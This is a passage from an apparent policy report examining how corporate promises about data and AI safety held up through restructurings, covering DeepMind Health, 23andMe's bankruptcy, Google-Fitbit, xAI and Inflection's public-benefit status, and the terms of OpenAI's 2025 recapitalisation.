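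DeepMind seems to have broken the promise as it had worded it, but Google probably kept the narrower promise not to mix patient records with its users' accounts. The access logs would be the best evidence of whether Google kept that promise. According to *Key Q&A for media*, DeepMind logged every access to patient data, and both the Royal Free and the independent reviewers could examine the logs. University College London Hospitals said that automatic logging of access to its research data would continue under Google. But once the reviewers had gone, the public had to rely on the hospitals to check the logs.

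Patients also had difficulty getting a court to hear them. Andrew Prismall sued Google UK Limited and DeepMind Technologies on behalf of the 1.6 million people whose records the Royal Free had originally provided. The claim was for misuse of private information and did not concern the later move to Google. The Court of Appeal ended the case in December 2024 with its judgment in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that Prismall could represent all 1.6 million people only if every one of them had a viable claim. The court held that not all of them had a realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of proving that what happened to them was more than trivial.

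### 23andMe in bankruptcy

23andMe sold DNA tests directly to consumers and kept the results. It suffered a data breach in October 2023 that many security experts consider avoidable, according to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025). In March 2025 it filed for bankruptcy, and the genetic data of more than 15 million people went up for sale.

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), mostly did not apply to 23andMe. It covers health plans, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and businesses that handle data on their behalf. A company that sells test kits to consumers is normally none of these. HIPAA may therefore protect a genetic result in a hospital's files but not the same result in 23andMe's. 23andMe's customers had to rely on the company's privacy statement,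 state laws and a special rule in the federal Bankruptcy Code.

That rule, in section 363(b)(1) of the Code, applies to a company that has told its customers it will not transfer their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties, if the policy is in force when the bankruptcy case begins. The company can then sell the information in only two ways:

- The sale is consistent with the policy.
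- A consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and after a hearing the court approves the sale. The court must consider the facts and conditions of the sale and find that nobody has shown that it would violate other laws.

The rule offers limited protection. The ombudsman advises the court but cannot stop a sale. The burden is on objectors to show that another law forbids the sale. The rule also does not restrict a company whose policy allows transfers, which gives companies a reason to write that permission into their policies. 23andMe's privacy statement allowed it to sell or transfer personal information in a bankruptcy, and provided that the statement would continue to apply to the information after it passed to a new owner.

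Regulators were not willing to rely on this. The FTC wrote to the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, saying it expected 23andMe to comply with its privacy statements. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, more than 25 state attorneys general and the US Trustee Program itself asked for an ombudsman. Some of them argued that 23andMe had amended its privacy policy so often that somebody independent needed to work out which version covered which customer's data. 23andMe instead proposed a "customer data representative", whose remit included identifying privacy issues and checking whether the buyer could store the data securely.

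The company dropped this idea by the end of April. Under the agreement that replaced it, which Guerrini and McGuire (2025) describe, an ombudsman would examine the buyer's security, the sale's costs and benefits for customers, and whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies and the law. He would also suggest changes that could reduce any harm. Guerrini and McGuire wanted him to examine the buyer's position on investigative genetic genealogy, in which police upload an unknown person's DNA profile to a database to find relatives. A new owner could expose customers to a new risk of this kind without selling anybody's data.

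The ombudsman was Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University. His work began in earnest on 19 May, when the drug company Regeneron emerged as the buyer of most of 23andMe's assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *23andMe's Genetic Data Trove Rests on Professor as Protector* (2025). Regeneron had bid $256 million and agreed to follow 23andMe's privacy policies and the applicable law. Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, then asked the court to reopen the bidding. Telehealth & Telecare Aware's *Anne Wojcicki asks 23andMe bankruptcy court to reopen bidding on 12 June* reports an offer of $305 million from TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit she had created. Regeneron did not raise its bid.

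Richards filed his report on 11 June, while both bidders were still competing. He could not "conclude with certainty" that a sale would be consistent with 23andMe's privacy policy and other statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025). He recommended getting "separate, affirmative consent" from customers before a sale to either bidder. MLex's *23andMe ombudsman says sale of data could violate privacy policy, other laws* (2025) reports that he also found a sale could violate laws outside the Bankruptcy Code.

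Two days before the report, 27 states and the District of Columbia had sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. Several states have genetic-privacy laws that require consent before a testing company shares data with a third party, so selling without it might have been the kind of violation of "other law" that a court must look for under the bankruptcy rule.

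The judge nevertheless approved the sale to TTAM on 27 June without first requiring separate consent from customers, which Richards and the states had wanted. TTAM agreed to honour 23andMe's existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data or withdraw from research, and set up a consumer privacy advisory board.

The company had more than 15 million customers, many of whom had probably not thought about their test for years, so requiring their consent would have removed a large part of the database from the sale. This would have hurt the creditors, whom a bankruptcy sale is supposed to pay, and could also have hurt medical research, because a smaller database is less useful. But customers who ignore an email have not decided to trust a new owner, and their DNA can reveal information about relatives who never bought a test.

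Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, see the sale as evidence that US law does not fully protect genetic data, and they expect more such sales. Supporters of the sale could reply that very little had changed, because the founder, Wojcicki, was back in charge and the new owner had no shareholders demanding a profit. Ram and colleagues accept that customers might feel relieved that the data had not gone to different leadership. Wojcicki's return is only partly reassuring, though, because she also ran the company at the time of the 2023 breach.

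The nonprofit form may help a little more, because a state attorney general can hold TTAM to its purposes, but it does not prevent a later sale of the data. TTAM's privacy advisory board is a weaker protection. Like the DeepMind panel, it can only give advice, though TTAM agreed to create it as part of a court-approved sale.

The wording of 23andMe's privacy statement and outside pressure on bidders together did the most to protect its customers. The statement already applied the same limits to a new owner, and regulators and the ombudsman made it difficult for any bidder to win without publicly accepting those limits. If 23andMe's shareholders had sold their shares outside bankruptcy, section 363 would not have applied and there would have been no statutory ombudsman.

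### Google buys Fitbit under conditions

The European Commission had the power to block Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. It cleared the deal on 17 December 2020, after Google offered commitments to address its competition concerns (*Case M.9660*, 2020). One of the main concerns was that health data from millions of Fitbit users might strengthen Google's already entrenched position in online advertising.

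According to the European Commission's press release (2020), Google committed not to use health and wellness data from Fitbit devices and other wrist-worn wearables for Google Ads if the user is in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The commitment covers search advertising, display advertising and the services that connect advertisers with websites. It applies to sensor readings, including GPS, and to anything users enter by hand. Google must also keep the relevant data in a "data silo", technically separate from the data it uses for advertising.

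Google's promise is far more precise than DeepMind's "never connected". An engineer can test whether an advertising system reads from the silo, but it is much harder to test whether two things are "associated". Google also made this promise itself, to an authority that can enforce it, whereas DeepMind had promised something about Google that DeepMind had no power to guarantee once Google decided otherwise.

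The wording also covers some changes inside Google. According to EU Reporter, users must be able to allow or refuse the use of their health data by Google's other services, whether that data is in a Google or Fitbit account. Google therefore cannot escape this commitment by moving Fitbit's customers to Google accounts. The hypothetical hospital contract, by contrast, named only "Greyfell" and lapsed when somebody else bought the company.

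The commitments last for ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising by up to ten more if it justifies the need. An independent monitoring trustee checks whether Google is keeping its commitments and has access to the company's records, staff, facilities and technical information. The European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021) identifies the trustee as ING Bank's London branch and gives contact details for outsiders with queries. The trustee may also share its reports with the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's lead privacy regulator in the EU. DeepMind's reviewers had no comparable right to information about the parent company, and Google could not end the trustee's role by reorganising.

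The advertising commitment protects only people in the EEA, so it does nothing for a Fitbit user in the United States. Even in the EEA, other Google services may use the data if the user agrees. The Commission acted to protect competition. It wrote that some other concerns fell outside merger control and that there were "regulatory tools better placed to address them".

Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* objects more generally that the Fitbit commitments need constant monitoring for years and that Google can ask the Commission to revise them if market conditions change. Competition authorities usually prefer remedies that change a market's structure permanently, such as the sale of a business, because nobody then has to watch how the company behaves. According to Linklaters, this was also the first time the Commission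 had accepted a data silo as a remedy, so it had no earlier example of one working.

Compliance is difficult to judge from outside because the trustee reports to the Commission, and Fitbit's users have no direct way to find out whether Google has maintained the silo. An absence of public enforcement could mean that Google had complied fully, or that it had quietly corrected small breaches after the trustee noticed them. Published summaries of the trustee's reports, with commercial secrets removed, would help show which was true.

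The ten-year advertising commitment ends around the start of 2031 unless the Commission extends it. A heart-rate record from 2021 will still be personal information then, but without an extension, only data protection law and Google's own policies will restrict Google from using it for advertising.

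## Public benefit status and absorption by another company

The promises at DeepMind, 23andMe and Fitbit covered particular records. A public benefit written into a company's charter is much broader, because directors must consider it in everything the company does, but shareholders can vote to remove it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped its public benefit status about fourteen months after its formation and later became part of SpaceX, his rocket company. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, kept the status but lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

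### What the status requires

Such a company is called a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Delaware and a benefit corporation in Nevada, though the press uses "PBC" for both. The table compares the Delaware Code with the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits named in the charter | A "general public benefit" to society and the environment; specific benefits are optional |
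| Directors' duty | Balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the named benefit | Consider a list of interests, including shareholders, employees, customers, the community, the environment and the public benefit |
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Outside standard | Optional | Compulsory, but the company applies it to itself and needs no audit |
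| Vote to drop the status | Majority of the outstanding voting stock | Two-thirds of every class of shares |
| Merger that ends the status | Ordinary merger vote | Two-thirds of every class |
| Sale of substantially all property | Majority of the outstanding voting stock | Two-thirds of every class, unless the sale is in the usual course of business |

Delaware's rule was closer to Nevada's until July 2020, when Delaware dropped its supermajority requirement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) reports that a company had needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or stop being one. Mondaq's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment on Public Benefit Corporations* reports that the same threshold applied to mergers that turned PBC shares into ordinary ones. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment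 to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), Delaware was already less demanding than many states, some of which require outside evaluations, public annual reports or a special "benefit director".

Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares and 100 preferred shares, each with one vote. In Delaware, the holders of any 501 shares can normally end the PBC status. In Nevada, the holders of 34 preferred shares can block the change even if every other shareholder wants it. A founder cannot avoid this by issuing non-voting shares, because Nevada gives every class a vote on the change regardless of the company's articles. But only shareholders vote, so the rule helps the public only if enough investors in some class want to keep the status.

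A PBC is a for-profit company and need not be a "B Corp", which is a company certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental performance. B Lab can withdraw its certification, but it has no vote on a merger. A Delaware charter can require a PBC to obtain outside certification, but shareholders can later amend the charter to remove that requirement.

### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

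X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to *Nevada Incorporation of xAI* (2023), a page on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is Nevada's statutory definition of general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. The purpose did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI or safety. The statute only requires the company to assess itself against a standard set by an outsider, although The Decoder reported that an outsider had to assess the company every year.

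xAI was no longer a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report, cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. The change needed the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares, so xAI's investors must have agreed to it or been too few to stop it. Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed. In May 2025 a lawyer for xAI still described it as a PBC in a court case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control*, on OpenAI's announcement that month, also listed xAI among the companies with a PBC structure.

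When xAI dropped its public benefit status, the most concrete loss was the annual public report. Nevada gives a company 120 days after the end of its financial year to send the report to shareholders, so xAI could have owed at most one by then. Its investors also lost the right to vote, class by class, on any later merger that would have ended the status. That might not have mattered, since the same investors had just agreed to give up the status.

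Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status when xAI dropped its own status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). At the trial in 2026, he agreed that operating for profit created "some safety risk" and that xAI had this risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general. A PBC is also a for-profit company, so his admission would have applied equally to xAI before May 2024.

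Less than two weeks after dropping its public benefit status, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a revised one that August. The Seoul commitments were more specific than the weak legal duty xAI had given up, but they had no legal force.

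xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its planned share sale, treats this as a deal between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both. xAI did not become a benefit corporation again.

A 2022 FTC order required X to have a privacy programme with regular independent assessments. The order remained in force after X's parent changed, so this part of X's external oversight had a firmer basis than xAI's safety framework. But the merger put X, which held users' posts, under the same parent as an AI developer that wanted to use them. SpaceX states that its AI product relies partly on X's data and user content. The order limits how X handles personal information but does not require X to stay separate from an AI developer.

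SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings, the parent of xAI and X, on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and facing growing regulatory scrutiny after its chatbot, Grok, spread sexualised images.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX warns investors there that he will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. This changed little for xAI's safety framework, because Musk already controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it. The purchase did remove xAI's separate group of investors, who might have objected if the company abandoned its safety policies, although there is no public sign that they ever raised such an objection.

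**The new name.** In July 2026 the company announced that its name was now officially SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence", Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Musk did not say when the change would happen (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*).

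If SpaceXAI is the old subsidiary renamed, the Seoul signature and the framework still apply to it, because a change of name does not release a company from its obligations or commitments. If SpaceX absorbed the subsidiary by merger, SpaceX inherited its legal duties, but those do not include the voluntary commitment made at the Seoul summit. In both cases, xAI no longer operates as an independent company, and SpaceX's managers and directors are the people who could keep its promises.

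Legislation has been a better safeguard. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the EU's AI Act and frontier AI laws in California and New York as risks for xAI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework but must publish the new version and explain the change. These duties apply to whoever develops the models, so SpaceX could not have avoided them by buying xAI or renaming it.

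A court can also refuse to treat companies with the same owner as separate. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian financial assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged violations of the law by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and it cites the freeze in its prospectus when warning investors about "unstable, capricious, or malicious legal regimes". Its complaint has some merit, because SpaceX had other shareholders with no connection to X. The freeze was an exception to the rule that an obligation binds only the entity that has it, and restructuring would do little to help a company escape its obligations in a court that took this approach.

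### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Suleyman, who had chosen DeepMind Health's reviewers, co-founded Inflection in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. In March 2024 he, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft, where Suleyman took charge of consumer AI. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and shifted to selling AI to businesses.

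The deal did not change Inflection's charter, so its shareholders did not have to vote on its PBC status. Even Nevada's stricter rules would probably not have required a vote. They cover a sale of substantially all of a company's property, but employees are not property, and a company that grants a non-exclusive licence to its models still owns them.

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal was a merger under UK law, because Microsoft had gained Inflection's core team and its know-how as well as rights to use its technology. The authority cleared the deal because Pi had a very small share of chatbot use in the UK and it did not think Inflection was a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. A regulator can therefore treat mass hiring as a restructuring, but this review was about competition, and nothing in the authority's reasoning concerned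 Inflection's public benefit or its promises about safety. If the authority had found a competition problem, it might have obtained conditions like those the European Commission secured from Google over Fitbit.

Inflection had made some of those promises to the White House in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and reporting on their capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this first version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4. A company that stops building such models can keep the promise without doing anything. Inflection's commitments had probably lapsed in practice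 once its team had gone.

Microsoft had signed the same commitments on the same day, so the public may have lost little when the staff moved there. This was luck, because nobody would have had grounds to complain if Suleyman's team had joined a company that had not signed. Unlike the company they left, Microsoft is an ordinary corporation with no duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its staff left. A list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of which companies are doing the work the commitments cover.

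### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that eventually signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team discussed the rest.

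The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Inflection scored 36.7%, the lowest of the seven original signatories, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies, including Inflection, scored zero. The average for this area is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.

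A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because the researchers gave no credit for unpublished work and most of the commitments did not require publication. Companies may also have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

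The study cannot show whether Inflection scored 36.7% because it lost its staff, since it measured each company only once, nine months after the departures. Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI had the same score without a similar exodus. Inflection was also close to the 40.7% average for the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of the largest developers. xAI was not scored because it never signed the commitments.

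The method could also miss the damage from a restructuring. Inflection and Google were the only companies to get the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Inflection earned it by publishing descriptions of its procedures, but these can stay online after the people who followed the procedures have left. A better test would have scored Inflection before March 2024 and again a year later, alongside similar companies that had kept their staff.

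According to the paper, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had carried out their commitments, and only Inflection did not reply. It may have been too busy, or nobody still at the company may have been responsible for answering.

### Permission or obligation

Defenders of PBC status can reply that neither case is a failure, because the law was meant to permit public-minded decisions, not compel them. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation may sue directors who turn down a profitable deal for the public's sake, and PBC status protects directors from such suits. On this view, Inflection's board was free to take Microsoft's money or to refuse it.

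The statutes mostly support this reading. In Delaware, a director's balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Without a conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Nevada directors do not have to put any one interest first unless the company has stated that it will prioritize a specific benefit. They also owe no damages if the company produces no public benefit.

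But both laws do require directors to follow a process. Delaware's directors "shall" balance the three interests and Nevada's "must consider" the whole list, so a board that never discussed the public benefit would be breaking the law even if its decision was defensible. Outsiders can rarely see whether a board has followed this process. Nevada's public report is therefore valuable, because the board must state in it whether the company failed to pursue its public benefit in any material respect.

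The defence also weakens the case for treating the status as a governance commitment. Permission to put the public first is useful only if directors want to do so, and shareholders choose the directors. One person controlled xAI. The status could have protected him from investors who wanted more profit, but it did not protect the public from him. Companies can make the status more demanding. A Nevada company can name a specific benefit and give it priority, and a Delaware company can state in its charter that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they fail to balance the interests the law requires them to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and each has also given a body other than its ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors.

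## Control by a nonprofit: the terms of OpenAI's restructuring

At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses the directors. A nonprofit controls a company if it can appoint and remove the company's directors or manage the business itself. Owning shares does not necessarily give it control, because an ordinary share mainly carries a claim on profits and one vote among many. For example, if a charity held a single special share with the right to elect Tarn's whole board, and Greyfell held all the ordinary shares, the charity would control Tarn without receiving any of its profits.

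OpenAI's nonprofit used to manage the business. It now chooses the directors who do, as shareholders would, which is also a weaker form of control. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's view that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form".

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares. The founding documents, which accompany its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), dedicate its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes and forbid any private person to profit from it. The directors could elect and remove one another, with or without cause for removal. No outsider could dismiss them, though an attorney general could sue if they neglected the charity's purpose.

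The directors could also vote to rewrite that purpose. In 2015 it was to fund AI research and to open-source the technology "when applicable". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the later version, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

By 2018 OpenAI's board had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power the nonprofit needed. The next year it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and employees could earn. According to OpenAI (2019), the cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors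 could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The nonprofit ran this business through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, so its board could give the managers orders as well as dismiss them. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in a subsidiary further down the corporate structure, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. But OpenAI had designed the arrangement itself, and it warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

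In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed him and his co-founder Greg Brockman as directors, but the staff's threat to leave brought Altman back. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) gives a more favorable account, in which the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever" with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The nonprofit's board kept all its legal powers, but most of the directors who had used them were gone, and their successors knew that the staff could force the board to reverse a decision by threatening to leave.

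The first plan to end nonprofit control came in December 2024, when OpenAI (2024) proposed that a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that investors wanted conventional shares. It later told California that many investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing that structure.

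Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 in response to news of the restructuring plan. Not For Private Gain argued in an open letter that the nonprofit had no legal power to give up control, because control over how AGI is developed was central to its charitable purpose. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California to protect the charity's assets.

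On 5 May 2025, OpenAI reversed its earlier plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. OpenAI (2025) credits the change to civic leaders and discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The decision left Altman "only partway toward his goal", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). OpenAI also dropped the profit caps in the same announcement. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many competitors.

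The restructuring, a recapitalisation, closed on 28 October 2025. Investors, employees and the nonprofit exchanged their old interests for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

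| Stage | Who could remove the directors | What the directors had to serve | Who received the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The directors themselves | The charitable purpose | No private person |
| Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors, who also managed the business | The mission and the OpenAI Charter, ahead of profit | Investors and employees up to their caps, then the nonprofit |
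| After November 2023 | The same people in law, though staff had shown they could reverse a dismissal | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| First plan, December 2024 (abandoned) | Presumably the PBC's shareholders | A balance between shareholders, people the company affects and the mission | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Revised plan, May 2025 | The nonprofit | The same balance | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
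| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | The nonprofit and, within limits, a two-thirds vote of shareholders | The mission alone on safety and security, otherwise the same balance | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |

### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the recapitalisation, but each agreed not to object, on conditions. California's are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection", and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Jennings obtained in return. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

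The California and Delaware conditions largely match. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared them paragraph by paragraph and found that the only substantive commitments without a Delaware counterpart concern California itself, such as keeping both headquarters in the state.

The California memorandum is between the nonprofit and the attorney general. The PBC is not a party, although many of the promises are about what it will do. The nonprofit can keep those promises only while it controls the PBC, much as DeepMind could promise to keep data away from Google only while Google did not interfere. The PBC's charter and contracts with the nonprofit partly fill this gap. The charter contains some of the terms and binds the PBC directly, and the memorandum requires contracts for others.

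The nonprofit's control rests on its Class N shares, which carry power over the PBC's board and little or no claim on profits. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but that power is not exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

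This power is limited. If each ordinary share has one vote, the shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes when the deal closed. They would have needed about nine-tenths of those votes, including Microsoft's, to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacement. Even so, a director who annoys investors is now at greater risk of removal than under the old structure.

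While the nonprofit holds Class N, the PBC needs its written agreement before taking any action in the first six rows of the table below. The last three rows cover other decisions about control. "The state" means California unless the table specifies otherwise.

| Decision | The nonprofit's role | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the PBC's governance guidelines | Must approve | No notice |
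| Amending the charter article that contains the mission | Must approve | 21 days' notice of any change to the mission |
| A "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Must approve | 21 days' notice if control of the PBC changes |
| Issuing more Class N shares | Must approve | No notice, unless a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
| Creating other shares that vote on directors | Must approve, with an exception for some Class B shares | No notice, unless a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
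| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder | Must approve | 21 days' notice if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Must consent | 21 days' notice, to California only |
| Changing the safety committee's authority in a material way | Its board decides | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
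| Giving up the Class N shares | Its board decides | No notice requirement that names this decision |

The memorandum gives California no veto over any of these decisions. The state can use the 21 days to examine a proposal and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it. A notice without all the material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But once the period ends, the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to wait for an answer.

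On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule answers part of an objection that Not For Private Gain raised in May. A PBC director appointed by the nonprofit normally has the same balancing duty as one appointed by investors. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might feel bound to decide the same way. The objection was somewhat overstated, because the duty gives directors a lot of discretion and the nonprofit could choose people who would use it for the mission. The new rule removes the problem for safety and security decisions, but the balancing duty still applies to all others.

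Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The rule covers everything the safety committee does, but the memorandum has no general definition of such an issue. Halting a dangerous model clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law or giving safety researchers less computing power might not.

The mission can also bring financial considerations back into directors' decisions. The OpenAI Charter says that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director could therefore sincerely argue that delaying a release would harm the mission by making OpenAI lose its lead. The rule would forbid the director to consider shareholders' losses, but probably not to make that argument.

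The **Safety and Security Committee**, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety practices across the company. It can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it when the deal closed. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's, but can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware's conditions include all of these powers.

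The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, in line with practice before the recapitalisation. OpenAI must give California the contract and any material amendment, but need not publish them. The committee's basic authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published by September 2026 either. Outsiders can therefore read that the committee may halt a release, but they cannot tell how much else needs its approval.

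The wording is also ambiguous about whether the committee's powers can be reduced. The committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, which sounds permanent. But the next sentence requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which suggests that the nonprofit's board may change it. California could reasonably argue that the board may adjust how the committee works but not take away its power to halt releases.

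The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to staff, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year.

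**Disputes and termination.** The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes under the memorandum, which sets no fines or other penalties. Unlike the Fitbit commitments, the memorandum has no end date, and it can end only if OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. But California elects its attorney general, and a future one could agree to end the memorandum without asking a judge or holding a hearing.

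The California attorney general's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact. If it did not, the attorney general might still be able to challenge the deal, but unwinding it would be very difficult in practice because investors have since relied on it.

### Four hard cases

**The nonprofit could give up its Class N shares.** Its control and its six approval rights last only while it holds the shares, and the decision to give them up is "in the control of the NFP Board". If the board did so, the promise of nonprofit control would lapse without OpenAI breaking it, as the hypothetical hospital's promise did when its wording no longer fit the facts.

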